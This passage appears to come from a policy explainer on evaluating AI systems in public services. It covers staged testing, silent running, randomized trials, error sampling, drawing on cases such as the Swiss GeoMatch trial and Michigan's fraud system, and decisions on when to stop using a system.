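The pandemic probably reduced the benefit too. The trial found no clear effect for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, when GeoMatch's highest-ranked cantons were no better for them than those ranked slightly lower. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the share of months in work over three years rose by 3.9 percentage points. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but it fits what they know about GeoMatch, which had been trained on data from a labour market that had since changed.

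Placement officers followed 97% of recommendations without knowing which came from GeoMatch. This makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show how they would treat a recommendation labelled as AI.

### From past cases to a live service

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends a small test, a larger pilot, and repeated evaluation after roll-out. It leaves technical tests of the AI system to other guidance. Combined with a retrospective test and silent running, in which the system processes live cases but staff don't see its output, its advice suggests this sequence:

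| Stage | Harms it can reveal | Harms it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Frequent errors, known dangers, gaps between groups | Anything caused by how people react |
| Silent running | Missing documents, slow responses, errors on new kinds of case | Misuse by staff |
| Limited trial | Ignored warnings, overreliance, extra work | Rare or slow harms |
| Continued monitoring | Rare harms, declining accuracy, long-term effects | Harms that nobody reports or looks for |

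Before running a system silently, a public body should decide who will watch for alerts about immediate danger and when that person must step in. In Nairobi, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent system had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Nobody knows whether the alerts would have saved the patient.

Under the guidance, teams running the limited trial should consider random assignment before other designs. If it would be unfair to deny some offices the system permanently, the public body can randomly choose which offices get it first. Comparing the trial with old files is weaker because work can improve during a trial for reasons other than the AI. Magesh and colleagues found that adjudicators in Colorado wrote better questions during the trial even without AI. Under the guidance, teams should also record how the service performs before the trial and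 design the trial to detect different effects on different groups.

Once the system is in general use, complaints can give the earliest warning if people know that AI was involved. Appeals carry more authority but take longer, recently 35 weeks on average, so a fault introduced in January might not show up in tribunal results until September.

Neither covers people who give up, so the public body should also have experts review a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody challenged. If they review 300 decisions a month, a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 4% would increase the expected number found from 3 to 12. As in a retrospective test, the sample should include extra cases from small groups.

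Linked records can reveal harms that no reviewer could find in the case file, such as rent arrears or a hospital stay after a wrong refusal. Checking whether the refusal caused the harm requires a comparison group, because refused claimants may already have been poorer or sicker. The public body can create one by continuing to handle a small random share of cases without the system, if doing so is safe and fair. Results may take years. In Switzerland, for example, employment in the two groups was almost the same for the first year.

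The system will also change. GOV.UK Chat's developers, for example, built it so that they can switch to newer models. Each time the model or its instructions change, the team should rerun the retrospective test and go back to silent running if the results differ much.

Before launch, the public body should also agree on what would make it stop using the system and who can give that order. Michigan's system produced fraud findings for almost two years before the agency stopped letting it decide cases on its own.
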